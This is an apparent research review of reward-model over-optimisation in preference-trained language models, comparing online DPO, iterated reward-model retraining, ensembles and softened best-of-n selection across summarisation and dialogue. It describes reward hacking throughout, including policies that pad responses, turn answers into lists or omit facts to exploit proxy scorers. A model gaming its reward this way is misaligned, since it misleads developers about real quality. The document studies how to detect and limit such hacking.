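| Labeller | Against the reference model | Against offline DPO | Against reinforcement learning from human labels |
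|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

When the labeller was the same size as the policy, the policy trained on fresh samples lost to the one trained on fixed human-labelled pairs nearly two thirds of the time. Human raters saw a smaller difference and gave the two policies 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5.

Guo and colleagues also tested a version that kept the fresh samples but replaced PaLM 2-L as the judge with a fixed reward model. It beat reinforcement learning against the same reward model, but won less than 30% of comparisons with the PaLM 2-L version. They attribute this difference to the reward model having been trained only on earlier responses, though it may also have been a worse judge from the start.

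PaLM 2-L did not change during training either. It was a general model, not one fitted to the reference model's responses, so there was no obvious distance from the reference model at which its judgements should become unreliable. But its biases were constant, and the policy had many chances to exploit them. Online DPO produced noticeably longer responses than the alternatives, though human raters also preferred its summaries to others of the same length.

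Developers can change such a proxy by rewriting its instructions. In the helpfulness task, asking the labeller to favour "helpful and very short" responses cut the average response length from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality scores also fell from 4.08 to 3.26, erasing most of the policy's gain over the reference model, which scored 3.19.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

The remaining option is to update the labeller. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with PPO instead of a preference loss. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it. The policies had 410 million parameters and most proxies had 70 million.

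Retraining helped considerably. The first-round policy's gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats, whereas fourth-round policies that restarted from the reference model kept positive gold rewards. With a fixed proxy, by contrast, the policy exploits the same errors further in each round.

Three design choices mattered to different degrees:

- **Which pairs to train on.** Pooling the pairs from every round worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this is simply the benefit of more data. But training only on the latest pairs also beat the first round, with the same number of pairs, so their freshness helped too.
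- **How to combine reward models.** With the small proxies, averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models was no better than using the newest one. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling the data.
- **Where to start the policy.** Restarting from the reference model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement but did not rescue the worst runs.

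Wolf and colleagues link the failure to recover to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. The earlier example with three responses shows why this would also weaken fresh preference pairs. If a policy gives an unjudged response probability p, the chance that two samples pair it with a different response is 2p(1 − p). This chance is 44% when p is one third but 0.4% when p is 99.8%, so a policy that has settled on a bad response almost never produces the comparison that would show the response is bad.

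The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence. Retraining on human labels would probably be harder, because the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent.

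### Do fresh samples cure the problem?

Tang and colleagues think alignment requires training on fresh samples. They add that offline losses need not do badly if developers keep renewing the data, which in effect makes the training online. On this view, the main problem with offline losses is that they let probability move to responses nobody has judged, and fresh samples correct this.

The opposing view is that fresh samples replace this fault with an older one, an explicit proxy that the policy can exploit. Wang and colleagues argue that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that cautious offline training with DPO can make reward hacking worse in a later online stage.

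Both sides have a point. Fresh sampling provides labels for responses that had none, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If the labeller overrates padded answers, more samples give it more opportunities to reward them. Tang and colleagues' own results support this. Their online policies also over-optimised in the end, and as those policies moved away from the original pairs, the proxy became less accurate on their responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports no consistent sign of reward hacking after training on improved responses, but its evidence is that scores on general benchmarks stayed stable, and a policy could exploit a reward model's stylistic biases without getting worse at maths.

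The clearest evidence that updates can fail comes from Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories using reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so their results apply only indirectly to preference losses. Claude Opus 4.1 provided the gold scores. The proxy was another copy of Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned to predict these scores and updated with grades of the policy's latest stories. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the gold scores, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 steps.

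Changing the proxy's instructions did little better. Ye and Benton gave the proxy a scoring guide based on the expert's feedback and revised the guide over four rounds. The gold score hardly improved after the first revision, and the policy recovered at most 35% of the gain from training directly on gold scores.

A proxy that learned from the expert's full written critiques did much better. With 20,000 graded stories at the start and 10,000 more at each update, the policy recovered the whole gain. With much less data, it recovered about 80%. When training restarted from the original policy, the second and third versions of this proxy, which had learned from later stories, again led to the full gain, but the first version, which was trained only on the original policy's stories, did not. Fresh samples were therefore necessary in this experiment, but they were enough only when the proxy learned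 the reasons behind the scores. These results come from one or two runs per method.

A preference label carries even less information than a score, at most one bit per pair. Online DPO may therefore be closer to the case that failed than to the one that worked, but Ye and Benton did not test it.

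## How results differ between summarisation and dialogue

Few experiments have applied the same method to both summarisation and dialogue with separate proxy and gold measures. The most complete is by Liu and colleagues, who tested their method RSO, which uses a reward model to filter the reference model's samples before preference training.

### RSO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues

In both tasks, the policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters and the proxy was a T5 reward model with 11 billion. A win means that the policy's output beat the target text the reference model had learned to imitate, which was the poster's own summary in summarisation and the dataset's preferred response in dialogue. The gold reward model was Google's PaLM 2-S, trained on the same comparisons as the proxy. The judge was PaLM 2-L, prompted with a few worked examples before each verdict. Human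 raters scored some outputs from 1 to 5.

In the tables, "human pairs" are the dataset's own comparisons. "Reference pairs" are samples from the reference model, labelled by the proxy. "RSO pairs" are made the same way, but with RSO's filter. "Raw hinge" is SLiC's loss on the policy's probabilities, and "ratio hinge" is the same loss with those probabilities divided by the reference model's. RAFT and ReST fine-tune on high-scoring samples without using pairs.

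Reddit summaries:

| Loss and training data | Proxy | Gold model | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 74.8% | 68.5% | 53.8% | – |
| ReST | 49.0% | 46.2% | 34.4% | – |
| DPO, human pairs | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 3.84 |
| DPO, reference pairs | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% | 3.74 |
| DPO, RSO pairs | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 4.02 |
| Raw hinge, human pairs | 86.9% | 79.8% | 60.5% | – |
| Raw hinge, reference pairs | 90.2% | 80.2% | 67.3% | – |
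| Raw hinge, RSO pairs | 93.4% | 84.4% | 69.3% | – |
| Ratio hinge, human pairs | 83.9% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 3.80 |
| Ratio hinge, reference pairs | 88.0% | 76.6% | 68.5% | 3.68 |
| Ratio hinge, RSO pairs | 92.8% | 83.5% | 70.8% | 3.97 |

Anthropic dialogues:

| Loss and training data | Proxy | Gold model | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 58.2% | 40.0% | 25.0% | – |
| ReST | 43.5% | 30.3% | 15.6% | – |
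| DPO, human pairs | 51.6% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 3.04 |
| DPO, reference pairs | 85.1% | 58.7% | 39.6% | 3.21 |
| DPO, RSO pairs | 86.9% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 3.37 |
| Raw hinge, human pairs | 36.0% | 27.6% | 15.7% | – |
| Raw hinge, reference pairs | 80.8% | 54.6% | 30.7% | – |
| Raw hinge, RSO pairs | 82.2% | 55.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Ratio hinge, human pairs | 49.6% | 37.2% | 22.9% | 3.33 |
| Ratio hinge, reference pairs | 82.4% | 56.6% | 36.0% | 3.56 |
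| Ratio hinge, RSO pairs | 84.4% | 57.8% | 38.6% | 3.60 |

The proxy looks much less trustworthy in dialogue, where RSO with the DPO loss has an 87% win rate under the proxy but 41% under the judge. But the three scorers also disagree about DPO on human pairs, which used no proxy labels, so part of the gap comes from how each scorer rates the target text. The judge can also declare a tie, which may lower its win rates.

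Gains in win rate are more informative than levels, but Liu and colleagues give no win rate for the reference model, so gains have to be measured from one of the other policies. The next table compares RSO with the DPO loss against two of these, DPO on human pairs and ReST. It gives the share of the proxy's gain that also appears under the other two scorers. This share depends on the scale, because a policy already winning 84% of the time has little room to improve, so the table also uses log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)] for a win rate p, which have no upper limit.

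| Gain | Proxy gain (points) | Gold share, in points | Gold share, in log-odds | Judge share, in points | Judge share, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From DPO, summaries | 8.0 | 76% | 46% | 52% | 24% |
| From DPO, dialogues | 35.3 | 65% | 51% | 48% | 43% |
| From ReST, summaries | 43.3 | 83% | 67% | 87% | 63% |
| From ReST, dialogues | 43.5 | 66% | 56% | 58% | 61% |

In percentage points, more of the gain carries over in summarisation than in dialogue in every comparison. In log-odds, more carries over in dialogue when the gain starts from DPO, and the two tasks are almost level on the judge's scores when it starts from ReST. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that proxy gains reflect less real improvement in dialogue.

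Human ratings are on a different scale, so no comparable share exists for them. RSO's average rating was higher than that of DPO on human pairs, by 0.18 for summaries and 0.33 for dialogues. In both tasks, raters picked RSO's output as the best of three more than twice as often as DPO's.

Human ratings conflicted most clearly with the automatic scores in summarisation. When proxy-labelled reference pairs replaced human pairs, the proxy, the gold model and the judge all scored the summaries higher, but human ratings fell from 3.84 to 3.74 with the DPO loss and from 3.80 to 3.68 with the ratio hinge. In dialogue, the same change improved both the automatic scores and the human ratings. These differences are small, and the study had only 47 raters, who completed a median of 16 tasks each.

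Liu and colleagues saw reward hacking with the raw hinge loss, again only in summarisation. On human preference pairs, its win rate was 2.6 points higher than the DPO loss's according to the proxy, but 7.2 points lower according to the judge. It was also 3.7 points higher according to the gold model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the proxy and so probably had some of the same errors. In dialogue, the raw hinge loss did worse on every measure, so the proxy did not falsely show an improvement.

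### BoNBoN and response length

Gui and colleagues also used the same policy across tasks, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained it with BoNBoN, which learns from the best and worst of eight samples, and compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO at several values of β. They trained the baselines on either the original pairs or the same best and worst samples.

The methods ranked in the same order in both tasks. BoNBoN reached a high win rate over the reference model with little change in length, while DPO and IPO needed much longer responses to match that win rate, in some cases nearly twice the reference model's average length. KL divergence did not capture these changes in length well, so a developer who monitored only KL divergence could miss them.

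In one dialogue prompt, a user asks whether a poker player can use mirrors to see opponents' cards. The BoNBoN model answers in one sentence that this is not an appropriate way to learn. The DPO model trained on the original pairs writes a paragraph about being banned from the game, distracting other players and getting into fights. The shorter answer seems at least as good here, but a brief refusal would be a poor answer to most requests for help.

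Gui and colleagues' experiment can't show whether over-optimisation differs between summarisation and dialogue, because it had no separate gold measure. They also removed dialogues with responses of 500 characters or more, which limited length in the task where it would otherwise vary most. For DPO, they tried smaller values of β in dialogue than in summarisation, so the baselines may have covered different KL ranges.

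### Reward models that agree until selection begins

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained many near-copies of the same reward model to measure how far models with similar test accuracy come to disagree under optimisation. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determines the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

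The three tasks were Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful dialogues, and XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The XSum reward came from a classifier that predicts whether one text supports another, so it measured only factual support. The table gives average accuracy on held-out data. The largest model was used only as the gold measure.

| Reward model | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogues | XSum |
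|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 65.8% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| 770 million | 69.3% | 68.5% | 88.3% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% | 69.2% | 91.3% |
| 11 billion (gold) | 79.5% | 71.5% | 92.9% |

Within each task and size, the standard deviation across the 25 models was at most 1.2 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used one model to choose the best of n samples and the others to score its choices. In dialogue, the average score that a 3-billion-parameter model gave its own choices rose from 0.59 at n = 1 to 2.29 at n = 32. Models with different pretraining gave those choices an average of 1.96, so their scores showed 81% of the gain. The table gives the same calculation for each size at n = 32.

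| Size | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogues, same pretraining | Dialogues, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 95% | 80% | 92% | 78% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% | 89% | 81% |

Selection creates about as much disagreement in summarisation as in dialogue. The comparison is nearly like for like because n and the reward models' architecture are the same, but the policies differ. The summaries came from a 770-million-parameter T5 model and the dialogue responses from PaLM-2-XXS, a small instruction-tuned model that Eisenstein and colleagues chose because dialogue requires background knowledge.

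Reward models disagree considerably in both summarisation and dialogue. Two 3-billion-parameter reward models with different pretraining scored the same summary highest out of 32 candidates 32% of the time, and the same dialogue response 35% of the time, compared with 3% expected by chance. Still, scores from reward models not used for selection kept rising with n, so best-of-n exaggerated the gain but did not reverse it.

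### How much ensembles helped

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Because preference data don't determine the zero point of the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This pulls every model's scores towards zero, so that taking a median or minimum across models is meaningful. The table gives best-of-n win rates over the reference model, as scored by the 11-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble averages five scores.

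| Task and reward model size | One model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogues, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogues, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogues, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

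Varying the pretraining added 3.6 to 5.8 points in summarisation (n = 64) and 2.5 to 3.7 in dialogue (n = 32). Selecting from more samples in summarisation may account for some of the difference. With PaLM 2-L as a separate judge, single models also did significantly worse than ensembles in both tasks, but varying the pretraining gave a significant advantage only in summarisation.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further, and the gold reward did fall. The next table compares the highest gold reward from a single reward model with the gold reward at the weakest KL penalty that has a result.

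| Reward model size | Summaries, highest | Summaries, weakest penalty | Dialogues, highest | Dialogues, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.40 | −1.78 | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| 770 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.32 | 2.25 |

The gold score falls further in dialogue at every reward model size, although the policies, the penalties and the gold models' scales all differ between the tasks. Averaging five differently pretrained reward models reduced the fall to about half a point in both tasks for the smallest size and eliminated it for the two larger sizes.

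### Different faults in each task

The reward model ensembles did not prevent several faults that every member rewarded. Eisenstein and colleagues found these faults by comparing the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning against the reference model's outputs and the training data.

- In helpful dialogues, about half the answers became lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of the responses in the data were lists, with no visible difference between preferred and rejected ones.
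- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
- XSum summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that the article might fail to support.

Reward model ensembles helped little on XSum, even when their members had different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every member led the policy to the same simple strategy of saying less.

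*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses this limit mathematically. As an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward. That average approaches the gold reward if the members' errors are independent and centred on zero. With five members, averaging cuts the standard deviation of independent errors by 55%, but it doesn't reduce an error they all share. If every member overrates lists by half a point, the average also overrates them by half a point.

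### Recent experiments with both tasks

Little in newer work allows a direct comparison of the two tasks. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), reinforcement learning improved both dialogue and Reddit summaries when the reward model adapted to the policy. However, the dialogue policies were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B, scored on two chat benchmarks, while the summarisation policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The DPO and SLiC results from Rafailov and colleagues are also hard to compare across tasks, because the summaries came from Pythia and the dialogues from Gemma.

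Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline IPO is better suited to comparing tasks, since it used policies of the same size and a separate gold model on every dataset. Online training's advantage was as large for helpful dialogue as for summarisation but smaller for the other two dialogue datasets, so the results don't show a consistent difference between summarisation and dialogue.

Summarisation and dialogue might behave differently for at least five plausible reasons, but only one of them, the quality of the starting model, has had anything like a controlled test.

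### Noisier labels in dialogue

Researchers agreed with labellers 77% of the time in the Reddit summarisation project and 63% of the time in Anthropic's dialogue project. If each person's verdict matches a common standard with probability a, and errors are independent, two people agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Under these assumptions, a is about 87% for summaries and 75% for dialogues, so even a perfect reward model would match the labels only that often.

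The reward models' accuracies are consistent with this difference. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, increasing the reward model's size from 3 to 11 billion parameters raised accuracy by 8.1 points on summaries but only 2.3 on dialogues, possibly because the dialogue models were already near their ceiling. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was 76.1% accurate on summaries, compared with 73.2% for the proxy. On dialogues, the figures were 70.2% and 69.8%, so the gold model was hardly better at predicting people's choices than the proxy it was supposed to check.

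Label noise can't explain the faults themselves, because XSum had by far the most accurate reward models and its policies still learned to leave information out. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues that in online DPO, it matters where a proxy disagrees with the gold evaluator as well as how often, and that agreement on a fixed dataset cannot capture disagreements on pairs that change during training.

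### Limits on length

Padding is a problem in summarisation as well as dialogue, even though summaries, unlike chatbot answers, have a natural limit in the length of their source. Reddit summaries doubled in length under reinforcement learning, and DPO and IPO lengthened outputs in both of Gui and colleagues' tasks. Of the two kinds of summary, one grew longer under a reward for general quality and the other grew shorter under a reward for factual support. What the scorer rewards seems to affect output length more than the task's natural length does.

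Different length limits also make the two tasks harder to compare. Eisenstein and colleagues allowed up to 256 tokens for a dialogue response, 128 for a Reddit summary and 64 for a news summary, so a policy could pad dialogue responses more than summaries, whichever reward model it was trained with.

The judges' instructions differ too. In the GPT-4 prompts printed in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), a good summary is "both precise and concise", whereas the only criterion in the dialogue prompt is helpfulness. The worked examples that Liu and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L also favour concise summaries and fuller dialogue responses. One includes a criticism of a summary for having two sentences that convey similar ideas. In a dialogue example, a long paragraph on tipping taxi drivers is preferred to a one-line answer as more comprehensive. A policy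 that pads its outputs would therefore tend to lose under the summarisation judge and win under the dialogue judge. A lower win rate for padded summaries would not show that padding had become more common in summarisation.

### A source text to check against

A judge can check a summary against the original post, but needs outside knowledge to check a general answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' worked examples, the preferred summary wins because the other contains "a major factual error". In a dialogue example about uses for sweet garam masala, the preferred answer suggests "sweet curries like risotto or köfte", though risotto is not a curry, and the explanation praises the answer's specific and diverse suggestions. These examples could teach the judge to penalise false statements in summaries but overlook them in dialogue.

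Human readers may have the same weakness. When asked for the fastest way to post a letter, the RSO policy recommends First Class mail and suggests Express for sending a large letter to several people at once. The US Postal Service's Express service is faster than First Class, but Liu and colleagues present this answer as the most helpful of four. It is much better than the DPO policy's answer, which repeatedly tells the user to ask for a tracking number.

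The proxy can be unreliable even when there is a source text, though. Liu and colleagues also applied their Reddit-trained models to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. RSO with the DPO loss won 69.4% of comparisons according to the proxy and 39.7% according to the judge, a gap of 30 points, compared with 21 on Reddit. With the raw hinge loss, switching from human pairs to reference pairs raised the proxy's win rate by 3.0 points and lowered the judge's by 0.4. The difference between Reddit posts and news articles may matter more here than whether there is a source text.

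Judges who have the source article can fairly easily check whether it supports a sentence in the summary, but it is harder for them to decide whether the summary has left out something important. The XSum policies exploited this difference. A useful test would have judges rate the same summaries with and without the source, or give a dialogue judge a reference document, but none of these experiments did either.

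### More than one good answer

Dialogue prompts usually allow more kinds of good answer than requests to summarise a post, so a policy may have more ways to score higher on a reward model without becoming more useful. The growing use of lists fits this explanation, since advice can be written as a list or as prose, but a list would be odd for a one-sentence summary.

Human raters in Liu and colleagues' experiment did not pick a single best response in about 32% of dialogue comparisons and 21 to 22% of summary comparisons. The higher rate in dialogue could reflect variety, but it could equally mean that the dialogue responses were all bad. Agreement between reward models on the best of 32 candidates doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Models with the same pretraining agreed less often in dialogue than in summarisation at every size. With different pretraining, the smallest models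 also agreed less often in dialogue, but the two larger sizes agreed slightly more often. The candidates also came from different policies, and the best response is easier to identify when a policy writes more varied responses.

### The quality of the starting model

A small model can summarise a post by reusing its sentences, but it can't answer a factual question if it hasn't learned the facts. Gui and colleagues show responses to a question about whether the world is flat or round. The reference model answered that it is flat according to the conventional theory. BoNBoN's answer was better but still called the world "flat to a great extent", and the model trained with DPO on the best and worst samples answered that the Earth is slightly hollow. Eight samples from such a reference model provide few accurate answers to choose from, so a large gain in proxy reward may mostly reflect tone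 and fluency.

Liu and colleagues tested a policy with 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million, keeping the datasets and DPO loss the same. The table gives the judge's win rates.

| Task and policy size | DPO, human pairs | DPO, RSO pairs | Share of proxy gain, in points | Share of proxy gain, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million | 67.7% | 71.9% | 52% | 24% |
| Summaries, 11 billion | 85.0% | 86.0% | 23% | 6% |
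| Dialogues, 770 million | 24.0% | 41.0% | 48% | 43% |
| Dialogues, 11 billion | 52.8% | 70.3% | 84% | 30% |

With a larger policy, RSO's win rate in dialogue rose from 41% to 70%, so much of the small policy's poor result came from its own limits. Win rates also depend on the target responses that the policy's outputs are compared with. In dialogue, Anthropic's language models wrote the targets, and a 52-billion-parameter model wrote those in the part of the dataset that Eisenstein and colleagues used. The summarisation targets were quick summaries by Reddit users, which labellers had already ranked below the outputs of good models.

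With the larger policy, more of the proxy's gain carries over to the judge in dialogue than in summarisation on either scale. The smaller policy shows the opposite order in percentage points. Model size is an imperfect stand-in for reference model quality, because a larger policy also learns more from each pair. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train same-size policies from better and worse reference models in both tasks, with the same judge instructions, KL range and length limit.

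## Limiting over-optimisation when choosing samples

Best-of-n can select a bad response because of a single inflated proxy score. Researchers have proposed other rules for choosing among the same n samples. Developers can use these rules to choose answers to queries or examples for fine-tuning, but most experiments have tested them only for answering queries.

### Choosing how hard to select

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples, but the developer has to know how many. Khalaf and colleagues estimate this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores, where the gold scores might come from a judge model that is too expensive to run on every query. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles and finds the n at which the expected gold reward stops rising. If g(q) is the average gold reward at quantile q, this happens where

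∫ g(q) · (1 + n · ln q) · q^(n−1) dq = 0, with q running from 0 to 1

Suppose the gold reward of a sample at proxy quantile q is g(q) = q − q⁶⁴. Gold reward then rises with the proxy up to about the 94th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 64), which peaks at 0.78 when n = 8. Best-of-64 gets 0.48, the same as a single sample.

The gold labels have to include responses that the proxy ranks near the top. If a developer labels 200 random responses, only about two of them fall in the proxy's top 1%, but nearly half of the responses selected by best-of-64 come from that range.

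Soft best-of-n keeps all n samples but makes the choice partly random. It picks response i with probability

exp(rᵢ/β) / [exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(rₙ/β)]

where rᵢ is the proxy reward and β is a temperature. With β near zero this is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β it is the same as taking one sample from the reference model. As n grows, the rule approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with penalty coefficient β.

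Suppose a reward model scores four responses: A gets 4.0, B 0.6, C 2.4 and D 1.5. At temperature β = 1, soft best-of-n picks A 76% of the time and C 15%. At β = 2, it picks A 52% of the time and C 23%. If A is an exploit, raising the temperature means it is picked less often but doesn't rule it out.

HedgeTune can also choose the temperature. At the best temperature, the covariance between gold reward and proxy quantile is zero among the selected responses. As long as the covariance is positive, shifting more probability to responses with high proxy scores raises the gold reward.

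Soft selection isn't necessarily better than lowering n. In the example with g(q) = q − q⁶⁴, a softmax over quantiles reaches at most 0.77 even with unlimited samples, while best-of-8 reaches 0.78. Khalaf and colleagues report a gain of about 10% from tuned soft selection when the proxy was wrong about the top 5% of responses, but they compared it with best-of-n at the same n, for n of about 50 or more, rather than with best-of-n at its own best n. With their trained proxies, some of which learned from labels with 25% noise, tuned soft selection reached the peak gold reward and avoided the decline.

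Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive the same softmax by maximising the average proxy reward plus β times the entropy of the choice. They also bound how far each rule can fall short of the best possible policy. With many samples, the bound for best-of-n depends on the proxy's largest error on any response. The bound for soft best-of-n uses a weighted average error instead, which is smaller, but adds a term β · log C, where C is one divided by the probability that the reference model produces a best response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.1 and a best response turns up once in 1,000 samples, that term alone is 0.69. Softening therefore improves the guarantee only when the proxy's worst errors are large compared with this term.

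Their experiment fits this. A language model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and a judge model supplied the gold scores. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. However, the harmlessness scores stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so both the decline and the reduction from softening were small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similarly modest benefit for models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, no single temperature was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

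### Staying close to the other samples

An exploit often looks unlike the reference model's other responses, and a selection rule can use this. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, pick the response y with the highest value of

r(x, y) + λ · (average similarity of y to the n samples)

Similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. The weight λ controls how much similarity matters. At λ = 0 the rule is best-of-n, and at a very large λ it returns the most typical sample regardless of reward. If A in the example above has an average similarity of 0.3 and C has 0.7, C overtakes A once λ exceeds 1.6/0.4, or 4.

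Jinnai and colleagues first tried a KL penalty, but in most cases it did not improve on best-of-n. KL divergence is sensitive to small changes in wording that barely affect an embedding, and it varied widely between ordinary samples. For one prompt about Broadway actors, the values for 128 responses ranged from 627 to 5,870.

The closeness rule was tested on general instructions and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with up to 128 samples from two language models. The three proxy reward models correlated weakly with the gold reward model (average rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40). In most settings, the rule got a lower proxy reward than best-of-n but a higher gold reward.

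The weight λ needs tuning for each task. With one of the proxies, the best λ was 0.05 for helpful dialogues and 2.0 for harmless ones. Jinnai and colleagues chose λ using gold scores on 1,000 development prompts, but later found that about ten prompts would have been enough to beat best-of-n.

Critics of the method consider comparing every pair of samples impractical, because the time required is proportional to n². With cosine similarity, the pairwise comparisons are unnecessary, because a response's average similarity equals the inner product of its normalised embedding with the mean of all the normalised embeddings. A more basic limitation is that closeness measures how typical a response is rather than how good it is. The rule can therefore reject an excellent but unusual answer, and it does not help when the proxy overrates something the reference model does often.

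### Combining several reward models

Coste and colleagues use an ensemble, scoring each response with k reward models, and compare three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

- **Mean:** m = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- **Worst case:** the minimum of R₁ to R_k
- **Variance-penalised mean:** m − λ · [(R₁ − m)² + … + (R_k − m)²]/k

Suppose two more reward models score the four responses from before, and λ is 0.5.

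| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.50 | 0.0 | −0.08 |
| B | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | **2.20** | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| C | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.90 | 1.2 | **1.77** |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | **1.5** | 1.50 |

Model 1's score alone selects A, the mean selects B, the variance penalty selects C and the minimum selects D. The scores are not enough to determine which choice is right. If B contains a false statement that only model 1 detects, choosing B by the mean is a mistake that the two cautious rules avoid. If model 1 wrongly gives B a low score, the cautious rules reject the best response.

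In Coste and colleagues' main experiment, every ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each. All five trained on the same pairs and differed only in data order and the random starting weights of the output layer. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and n went up to 12,500.

The ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with 25% of the labels flipped. Using the mean reward still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, but using the minimum or the variance-penalised mean did not. The benefits persisted with 35% of the labels flipped.

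Much of the 30% gain probably reflects better ranking rather than less over-optimisation, because the researchers found a decline hard to observe with clean labels at the values of n they could test. The percentages also depend on where the gold score's zero is set. Win rates avoid that problem and look more modest. The table gives the share of prompts on which the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single model's choice, at n = 12,500 and with 25% label noise.

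| Size of each reward model | Mean | Variance-penalised mean |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

At 44 million parameters, the minimum won 58.3%. The standard deviations are around one point, so by this measure over-optimisation had harmed the mean very little at that size. The gap between one reward model and several was larger, at least for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, which suggests that having an ensemble matters more than how its scores are combined.

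Ensembles need little tuning. Four members did about as well as five, and many values of λ worked. Held-out loss didn't predict which single reward models would over-optimise, so it could not replace an ensemble. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss did not show the decline seen in others with lower losses.

### Why averaging helps, and which errors remain

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives exactly what an imperfect proxy costs when the policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. That policy multiplies each response's probability by a weight w = exp(r/β)/Z, which averages 1 over the reference model's responses. The average gold reward under the policy is therefore the reference model's average of gold reward times w. Subtracting the average gold reward before optimisation leaves a covariance:

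gain in gold reward = Cov(gold reward, w)

The proxy's errors enter through the exponential in w, so a small β magnifies them. Developers can estimate the covariance from reference samples that have both proxy and gold scores, and use it to compare candidate reward models before training any policy.

Averaging k reward models helps by cancelling their independent errors. The paper proves that, as k grows, the policy's gold reward approaches its limit at a rate of 1/√k, so going from five models to twenty halves the bound on the remaining gap.

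In the worst case, the constant in this bound is exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute reward. For R = 1, that is 7.4 at β = 1 but about 5 billion at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is of little use when optimisation is strong. The theorem also covers only the mean, and the paper includes no experiments with ensembles.

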